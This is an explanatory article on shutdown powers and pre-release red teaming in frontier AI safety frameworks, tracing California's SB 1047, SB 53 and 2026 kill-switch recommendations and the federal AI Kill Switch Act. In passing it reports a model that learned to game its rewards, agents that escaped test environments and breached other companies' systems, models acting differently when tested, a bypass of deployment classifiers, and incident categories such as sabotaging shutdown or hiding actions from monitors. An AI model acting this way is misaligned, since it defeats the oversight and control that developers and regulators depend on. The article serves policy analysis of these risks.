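# Shutdown Mechanisms and Mandatory Red Teaming in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

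## What is required before release, and what "shutdown" means

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it will look for catastrophic risks in its most capable AI models and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Laws usually define them by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. The frameworks and related laws commonly include two controls. One is red teaming before release, in which people or automated tools try to make a model behave dangerously. The other is some power to hold back, restrict or stop a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

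The practice was voluntary at first. In October 2023, days before the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed policies that leading developers could adopt, including risk assessments before training and before release, and preparations to pause if safeguards were not ready. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish their own frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated one during 2025.

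Legislators have since written parts of this into law, so the texts now differ greatly in legal force. Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, carries penalties. A voluntary commitment, such as a company's own framework, lasts only as long as the company keeps to it, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that companies kept earlier such commitments unevenly. A proposal, such as the AI Kill Switch Act that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, obliges nobody unless the legislature passes it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer can sign it to help show that it complies with the AI Act.

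### From training run to release

A developer first collects and cleans data, then runs pre-training, which takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training the model learns general patterns from text, images and sound. The result is a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so it matters a great deal who holds a copy. In post-training the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, and trains it to refuse harmful requests. Engineers then build a system around the model, with filters, web access and other tools. The developer may deploy this system only inside the company, for staff to use in their work, or offer it to outsiders through an app, a programming interface (API) or a download.

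A framework can impose requirements at any stage from before training to after release. Before training, a developer can estimate the risk from earlier models and expert forecasts. During training, it can test the model at intervals and stop the run if necessary. The UK government's reason for starting this early was that a dangerous model can do harm without any public release, if someone steals or leaks it or if it causes damage in internal use. Outsiders also see least of internal use, and an audit confined to the weeks before public release would miss it. After release, the developer can monitor use and reassess the model when it gains new tools or further training.

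Most legal triggers are based on the training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Neither threshold counts inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, though a model can become more capable at that stage by working for longer or making many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴, well below both thresholds, in another that uses more computation at inference. The firm that trains a model, the firm that deploys it and the person who uses it are also often different, so a duty on the developer may not cover the party whose conduct creates the risk.

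### Why biology and cyber

Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Biological and cyber misuse stand out because a lack of expertise has kept many people from doing great harm in either field, and a model can supply that expertise. Developers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

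Some evidence supports this worry. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. When OpenAI prepared its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it ran a test of practical laboratory knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A written test is only limited evidence that a model could help someone produce a working weapon, and determining how test scores relate to that risk is one of the harder problems in biological red teaming.

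Because of the same focus, most frameworks give little space to other harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, though such imagery is already common.

### Testing ability and testing safeguards

Red teaming can test a model's capabilities or its safeguards, and the two are easy to confuse. In a capability test, evaluators try to find the most a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. In a safeguard test, they assume the model has the capability and attack the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse. Frameworks commonly call for capability tests before the developer adds safeguards, and for an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards.

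Two releases in June 2026 show why testing a model's underlying ability is no substitute for testing its safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were the same model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A test of underlying ability would give the same result for both, because the difference lay in the classifiers. The US government intervened three days after the public release, citing a way to bypass them.

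Neither kind of test can prove safety. Models increasingly recognise some tests as tests and behave differently in them, so evaluators may underestimate what a model can do. The results of safeguard tests depend on who is on the red team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues stress that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or time. As of February 2026, they also found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

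### Seven things people call a shutdown

If the tests go badly, or problems appear after release, the next step is some kind of shutdown. The terms "shutdown" and "kill switch" cover at least seven different measures.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment hold: no release, or a delayed one | The developer; a government with power over market access | Copies already in use inside the company |
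| Throttling: fewer or slower requests | Whoever hosts the model | Every request that still gets through |
| Suspending one user, account or pattern of use | Whoever hosts the model | All other users, and the same person under a new account |
| Withdrawal: ending all users' access | The developer, by choice or under orders | The developer's own internal use |
| Stopping inference | Whoever runs the servers | Actions that the model has already set going elsewhere |
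| Stopping a training run | The developer or the data-centre operator | Finished models, and saved versions of the unfinished one |
| Disabling every copy the developer controls | The developer | Copies in anyone else's hands |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, would require developers to maintain separate abilities to stop inference, to end user access, and to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The office's summary of the bill adds throttling and describes a graduated response from an initial slow-down to a full shutdown.

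The distinctions matter in practice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which amounted to suspending one class of users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. OpenAI's "pause" of August 2026 was much narrower than the word suggests, because development of the model, Astra, continued. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber-risk level in its framework, so it halted internal activities with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and moved it into isolated test environments.

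Stopping inference is a nearly complete way to halt a chatbot. An AI agent is harder to halt because it acts through a separate program that sends emails, places orders or changes files, and that program often runs on another firm's servers. Perez lists six sites where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. After the model stops, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and if its server is shut down, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and none of these steps recalls messages the agent has already sent or reverses payments it has already made.

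A training stop addresses a different problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference, and observes that restricting training is much less useful once a dangerous model exists. Governments could in principle act through hardware. The paper judged data-centre controls to be technically ready, but on-chip controls to lack even working prototypes. For now the developer decides whether to stop training, and may do so in private. Anthropic, for example, rolled back the training of one model in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards, and disclosed this only in August.

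The broadest shutdown requirement appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its "full shutdown" would have covered training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not models or derivatives outside that control.

### Copies the developer cannot reach

A developer can lose control of even a closed model, whose weights it does not publish. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was fighting the Pentagon's claim that it interfered with military uses of its technology. But it is technically ordinary for a customer to run a model on a network that the supplier cannot enter. Theft would also leave the developer without control,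 and the people holding the copy would be more likely to misuse it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone may download, deliberately gives up control of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. Safeguards also do not reliably stay in place after a download. Users can easily switch off external filters, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

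Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can still take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that modified versions also tend to lose the original's conditions of use. To stop a model that had spread this way, a government might have to police consumer computers, which Barnett and colleagues hope to avoid.

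For open-weight models, a deployment hold is the only stop that works, and it works only before release. Testing before release therefore matters more, especially capability testing, because evaluators have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as an attacker might and reported that they stayed below its high-capability threshold. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which by one estimate resists such tampering ten times better than defences they add later. But open weights have real benefits. They let researchers audit a model independently, let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let communities adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. These considerations apply to strong models as well as weak ones, as Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year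 behind the best closed ones.

### How much law requires a stop

In the 4 October 2026 version of his article, Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Only three of the seven concern a system in operation.

His result depends on what he counted. He included national, regional and international instruments written mainly to govern AI, along with technical standards and company frameworks. He excluded laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban an output, such as a deepfake. He also excluded bills, but discusses SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act separately. A provision qualified if it empowered an authority to order the interruption of a system or service, or required someone to carry out or enable such an interruption. Provisions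 for suspending a single user did not qualify.

The three that provide for stopping a running system are the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, and the AI law that Vietnam adopted in December 2025. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure and requires the organisations using them to suspend use when they see a risk, but it does not let any public authority trigger the stop itself. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies require suspension or recall. The other four, which are a second Korean act, two sets of Chinese measures and California's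 AI Transparency Act, cut off a service or a use. Counting the Californian act is generous, because it only makes a provider revoke a customer's licence when the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

The figure "seven of forty" makes the law look scarcer than it is. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately and none of which contains a stop. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which could not bind anyone. Counting the chatbot laws as one entry and excluding those twelve gives seven of sixteen. The count of three is more reliable because it does not depend on the denominator, though Perez acknowledges that his list is probably incomplete even by his own criterion.

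Most of these provisions concern AI systems or services, the products that companies build on top of a model. Perez found only one binding provision in the survey that applies to the underlying general-purpose model. It allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

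## California: from SB 1047 to a verified kill switch

California is home to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so a rule made there affects much of the industry. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later he told state agencies to study how California could require a "kill switch". As of early December 2026, the switch is only a recommendation, and no California law requires frontier developers to be able to stop their models or gives the state emergency power to order a stop.

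| Text | Status | Shutdown | Outside checks | Time limit for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Developer must be able to shut down before training starts | Yearly audit from 2026 | 72 hours |
| SB 53 with a committee's proposed changes (July 2025) | Superseded | Developer must disclose whether it can shut down | Yearly audit from 2030 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
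| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | In force since January 2026 | No requirement | Developer describes its use of outside evaluators | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (September 2026) | Signed, with procedures due in 2027 | No requirement | Certified assessors and a register of auditors | Not covered |
| State recommendations (November 2026) | Not law | Developer must show it can shut down; state can order it to | Mandatory and continuing | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe |

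### SB 1047: a shutdown built before training

Senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) for models that only a few companies could afford to build. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

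The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere.

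SB 1047 defined "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation" of "the training of a covered model", "a covered model controlled by a developer" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. A developer therefore had to be able to stop a training run and every copy it was running, for customers or for its own staff. The definition did not require a developer to be able to slow a model down, or to cut off one group of users while serving the rest. Anthropic could not cut off only some users when it withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

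The developer had to have this capability before beginning the initial training of a covered model. To stop every copy, it would need records of where the copies are and controls over the machines that run them, which would be hard to put together during an emergency.

The bill left the decision to use the switch with the developer. The developer's written safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown, and the developer had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying one out. The state's Attorney General could not order a shutdown directly, but could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a large computing cluster also had to be able to shut down any resources that customer was using to train or run models. A second company would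 therefore have had the technical means to act if the developer did not.

From January 2026, the 2024 bill would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties, including the shutdown capability. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and assessed the company's internal controls. The company would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report and show the Attorney General the full one on request. The bill did not specify how an auditor should test a shutdown capability, and it left auditing standards to regulations that the state's Government Operations Agency would write.

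Beyond shutdown, SB 1047 required a developer to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model or putting it to use. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

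### The veto and the open-weight objection

The case for SB 1047 was that safeguards had to be in place before there was proof they were needed. The bill's findings warned that AI without proper human controls might help create weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that followed, quotes the International AI Safety Report on this dilemma. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if society waits for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave it with no way to respond. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and two former employees of OpenAI wrote to Newsom criticising the company for opposing it.

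Newsom accepted much of this. In the part of his veto message reproduced in the committee's analysis, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". But he rejected any solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The news organisation CalMatters reported that he also argued the bill would curtail innovation. His demand for evidence has some force against the computing threshold and the ban on releasing risky models, since both depend on estimates of danger. It is weaker against the shutdown capability, which a developer could use whatever the danger turned out to be.

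OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face were among the technology companies that publicly attacked the bill as a threat to innovation, with "technically infeasible requirements", according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to download, and Hugging Face hosts such models, so whether they could comply depended heavily on how the bill treated open weights.

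The shutdown clause required little of an open-weight developer because it covered only the copies under that developer's control. A company that published its weights could comply by being able to switch off its own servers. Under other clauses, which had no such limit, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives of its model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and could not release the model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Because an open-weight developer loses control of the model at release, it would have had to meet that duty of care entirely before then, guarding against changes that other people would make later and that it might never learn about.

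"Infeasible" overstates the problem, since reasonable care requires effort but doesn't require success. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds, with one seat reserved for a member of the open-source community. Still, the required assessment of a sufficiently capable model might have led to a ban on publishing its weights, and good engineering might not have prevented it.

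### SB 53: from a duty to a disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group pressed for more transparency about how companies make and run their models. Jackson noted that its final report, from June 2025, did not mention a kill switch.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "light-touch" in July 2025. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, but the bill set no standard that either had to meet. They would have to explain whether and how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, which the bill then defined as risks of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

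The committee proposed several changes to strengthen the bill. One would have required a developer to disclose whether it could shut down a model under its control after a critical incident. The staff analysis stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only" and that the bill, unlike SB 1047 a year earlier, did not mandate the technical ability to shut a model down. A company that could not stop its model could have complied by saying so. That disclosure might have embarrassed the company or alerted a regulator, but it would not have obliged the company to build a way to shut the model down.

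The audit requirement also returned in a weaker form. The committee wanted a yearly outside audit, but only from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, so a developer with an undemanding protocol could have passed.

The final law included neither the audit nor the shutdown disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had changed the bill by September to address opponents' concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists frameworks, assessments of catastrophic risk, transparency reports, incident reporting and civil penalties as the law's main contents. It mentions neither audits nor shutdown. A year later, Newsom asked for advice on adding a kill switch and independent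 verification, which confirms that the law required neither.

The enacted law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is separate from the California AI Transparency Act that Perez counted among laws with a binding stop. The enacted law's heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. This makes previously voluntary promises legally binding, although each company still chooses most of what it promises.

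The developer has to describe in its framework how it tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and responds to serious incidents. Its report on a new model must state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The developer does not have to use outside evaluators or disclose whether it can shut the model down.

The Act addresses internal use more fully than many other laws do, but it makes less information public than the July draft would have. That draft would have required developers to post their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use on their websites. According to the California Legislature's digest, the enacted version instead requires them to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, through a confidential channel that the office was to set up. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, but the Act gives the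 office no power to stop it.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent threat, it has 24 hours and must tell law enforcement. The July draft counted a loss of control over a model as an incident if it caused death, injury or property damage, but the final text counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. Agents that escape a test environment and break into another company's computers may fall outside that clause if nobody is physically hurt, a gap that became important in the summer of 2026.

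### Certified assessors and a new order

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The law addresses the shortage of qualified auditors, which the committee had raised in 2025. It sets up certification for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. An IVO must show that it has the necessary expertise, uses credible methods and is independent of the companies it assesses. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and developers can decline to have an IVO examine their models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

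AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *AB 1405*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis of an earlier version, lists requirements against conflicts of interest and misconduct among the bill's main provisions, and records opposition from industry associations. The two laws regulate the people who do the checking but don't require frontier developers to submit to a check.

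Newsom moved towards mandatory rules nine days later. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he was responding to several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments, reached the internet and attacked other organisations. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned, warning that the technology could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in development. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", so federal regulation looked unlikely. The politics had also changed for Newsom, a likely presidential candidate who could present California as filling the gap.

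The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, adds attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products to the reasons for acting, and notes that some of the hacking by agents had gone undetected for months. It asked the Government Operations Agency, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, for advice on the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of several changes to the law:

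- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations
- having the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file independently verified
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases

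Continuous verification goes further than the yearly audit in SB 1047, which is useful because a developer constantly adds servers, customers, tools and new versions of its models, so a procedure that stopped every copy in March may miss some in June. An IVO with staff on site could notice such changes as they happened, if the developer let it see enough of the system.

The order required advice on the kill switch by 16 November 2026. Its 2027 deadlines concern the two new laws. The agency must publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs under SB 813 by 1 May, and must complete its preparations under AB 1405 and begin carrying out that law by 1 December. Organisations may therefore have no published criteria to apply under until May. Even if legislators required a verified kill switch early in 2027, there might at first be nobody certified to verify it.

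An executive order of this kind directs state agencies and places no duty on the companies. The legislature would have to pass a new law to create such a duty.

### The November recommendations

Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a professor at Stanford; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

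In 2025, California's SB 53 let developers set their own standards and then explain them. Under the new proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The agency moved from the idea of one switch to a system with several layers of intervention, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Each company would have to write a protocol for containing its models and shutting them down if necessary, and have that protocol verified. This design suits agents better than a single off button because stopping the model does not always stop the agent. It also corrects SB 1047's all-or-nothing approach, provided that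 the layers include milder steps such as limiting an agent's internet access.

The recommendations ask developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A demonstration is better evidence than a written assurance, but how much better depends on what the developer has to stop, under what conditions, and who observes the test. A test that the company arranges on a quiet day could miss the failures that matter in a real incident.

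The state would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown, which SB 1047 never offered. Accounts of when it could do so differ in emphasis. The governor's summary refers to "an emergency". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, describes a power to be used when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The second version is narrower and leaves the first decision to the people who know the system best. But it could delay a shutdown if officials had to wait for a refusal while agents were spreading, or if the company insisted that it had the problem under control. A bill would have to settle which version applies.

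The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Unlike an emergency order, which comes after something has gone wrong, a cap could stop a company from starting work that officials considered too dangerous. Officials would also have to judge research in progress, relying heavily on the company's own account of it.

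Both the verified protocols and the compulsory testing depend on independent assessors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them. The report therefore suggests that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggests considering whether officials should assign auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies choose them. If the legislature removed that last proposal, a developer could choose and pay the organisation that certified its kill switch.

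Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Faster reporting would give officials a better chance of using an emergency power in time. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know of an incident that a company has failed to report.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion on matters such as independent evaluation. The week the report was released, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face's systems, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. The state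 can use existing law to punish a failure of control, but a lawsuit comes months after officials would have needed to stop the agents.

### Is a switch enough?

Parag Amin, a lawyer whom Newsweek consulted, compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must already keep. The comparison works reasonably well for a model on the developer's own servers, where the equipment is cheap relative to the possible damage and nobody expects to use it often, but less well for copies outside the developer's control.

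Some critics accept the switch but think it acts too late in the chain of events. In October, a CalMatters commentary in the Santa Monica Daily Press, *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), welcomed Newsom's order but argued that the state should also regulate "delegated authority", an AI system's permission to act without approval at each step. Its main evidence is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate that their designers had not intended.

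This is a strong argument against relying on shutdown alone. Someone has to notice a problem before pressing any switch, and an agent with narrower permissions can do less damage in the meantime. But the agents in the same incident found a route that nobody had meant to give them, so these restrictions need reliable technical controls, and a means of stopping the agent is still necessary if those controls fail.

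Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers based on summaries of the Californian and federal proposals, observes that the state's power depends on an "emergency", which is a matter of judgement and cannot be measured. Without agreed evidence for declaring one, officials would have to decide under pressure. They might shut down a harmless model after a false alarm, or hesitate over a dangerous one for fear of being wrong. Specific triggers, such as a model acting outside its test environment, would make decisions faster and easier to review. They would also miss dangers that nobody had foreseen, so a workable law would probably need both triggers and some room for judgement.

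The same commentary warns against a "paper control", an order that a company cannot carry out or whose effects on other systems nobody has mapped. By late 2026 businesses and public bodies had built frontier models into their own services, and an abrupt shutdown could interrupt all of those services at once. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they shut a model down. Officials who order a shutdown will also need information about that disruption, and the developer and its customers hold most of it.

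## The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed a federal kill switch almost four months before California's report recommended a state one. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives. The same day, six other members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a much longer bill on safety frameworks, auditors and emergency orders. Another bipartisan group published the outline of a SAFE AI Act in November, but none of the three proposals is law.

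The sponsors of the first bill cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). They said their bill addressed the problems behind both, but its wording fits neither case well.

### Who the Kill Switch Act covers

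The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. In the text published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, an AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to third parties through an API, a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

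The bill counts only revenue from the technology, so it would not cover a well-funded laboratory that had trained a dangerous model but sold little. It could cover a software company with a large business built on someone else's model, even though that company could stop only its own use of the model. The bill may also not cover open-weight releases, because a download is not clearly a "similar mechanism" to an API or a hosted service. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter, taking into account how developers release their weights, and could use these updates to narrow some of the gaps.

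### Four required abilities

Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered entities to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- end user access
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the technology down

The bill does not define the last of these, so it is unclear what it adds to the first. It could mean halting the separate programs through which an agent acts, or only stopping inference on every server. California's SB 1047 did specify that a full shutdown included training.

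The sponsors' summary describes throttling as a required ability, but the bill only directs the Secretary to "consider" requiring it, along with other graduated measures. These include disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital or bank that had built services on the model would badly need such a fallback, but the Secretary could leave that measure out of the rule.

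The bill also does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. The Secretary would publish standards for shutting a model down, but these would be voluntary and could come three months after the rule. Officials could investigate and issue subpoenas at any time, but they would be required to verify compliance only after an order. California's November recommendations are stricter on this point because they would require developers to demonstrate that they can carry out a shutdown.

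### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
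- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Three of the four require no harm, and the last is so broad that an agent switching off a safety restriction to finish a routine task could qualify. The Secretary could therefore often step in early with models that act on their own, even though an incident must happen first.

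The bill is much weaker against misuse by people. Suppose testers find that a released model will guide a novice through making a pathogen. Nobody has died, and the model is doing what its user asked and hiding nothing. The bill's examples of lost control are models that defy instructions, change their own rules, subvert monitoring or get hold of their own weights. On the more natural reading, then, the Secretary would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage, though a government lawyer might argue that the model is pursuing a goal its developer never intended. A bypass of safeguards, like the one that prompted the government to act on Fable 5, is also not in itself a covered incident, so the Commerce Department might have needed its export law even with the bill in force.

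### After an order

An order must be proportionate to the incident and may call for any of the four abilities. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data recording how the system ran) and, as far as practicable, tell operators and users how the order may affect them. It must also confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, and officials must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work.

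The duty to preserve evidence begins when the Secretary issues the order. A company has 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary then needs time to decide, so routine deletion could destroy important logs before the duty applies. The duty also means that a copy of the dangerous model remains after a shutdown, and someone has to guard it.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date.

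The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $18.25 billion a year from a model, or $50 million a day, and defies a shutdown order for ten days would face a penalty of up to $200 million but keep $500 million in revenue. A company at the $500 million threshold would keep about $14 million and face the same maximum penalty. The maximum emergency penalty equals the revenue kept when a company earns $7.3 billion a year, so for the largest developers the fine alone may not outweigh the revenue lost by obeying. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is a stronger threat to them because a judge could order compliance.

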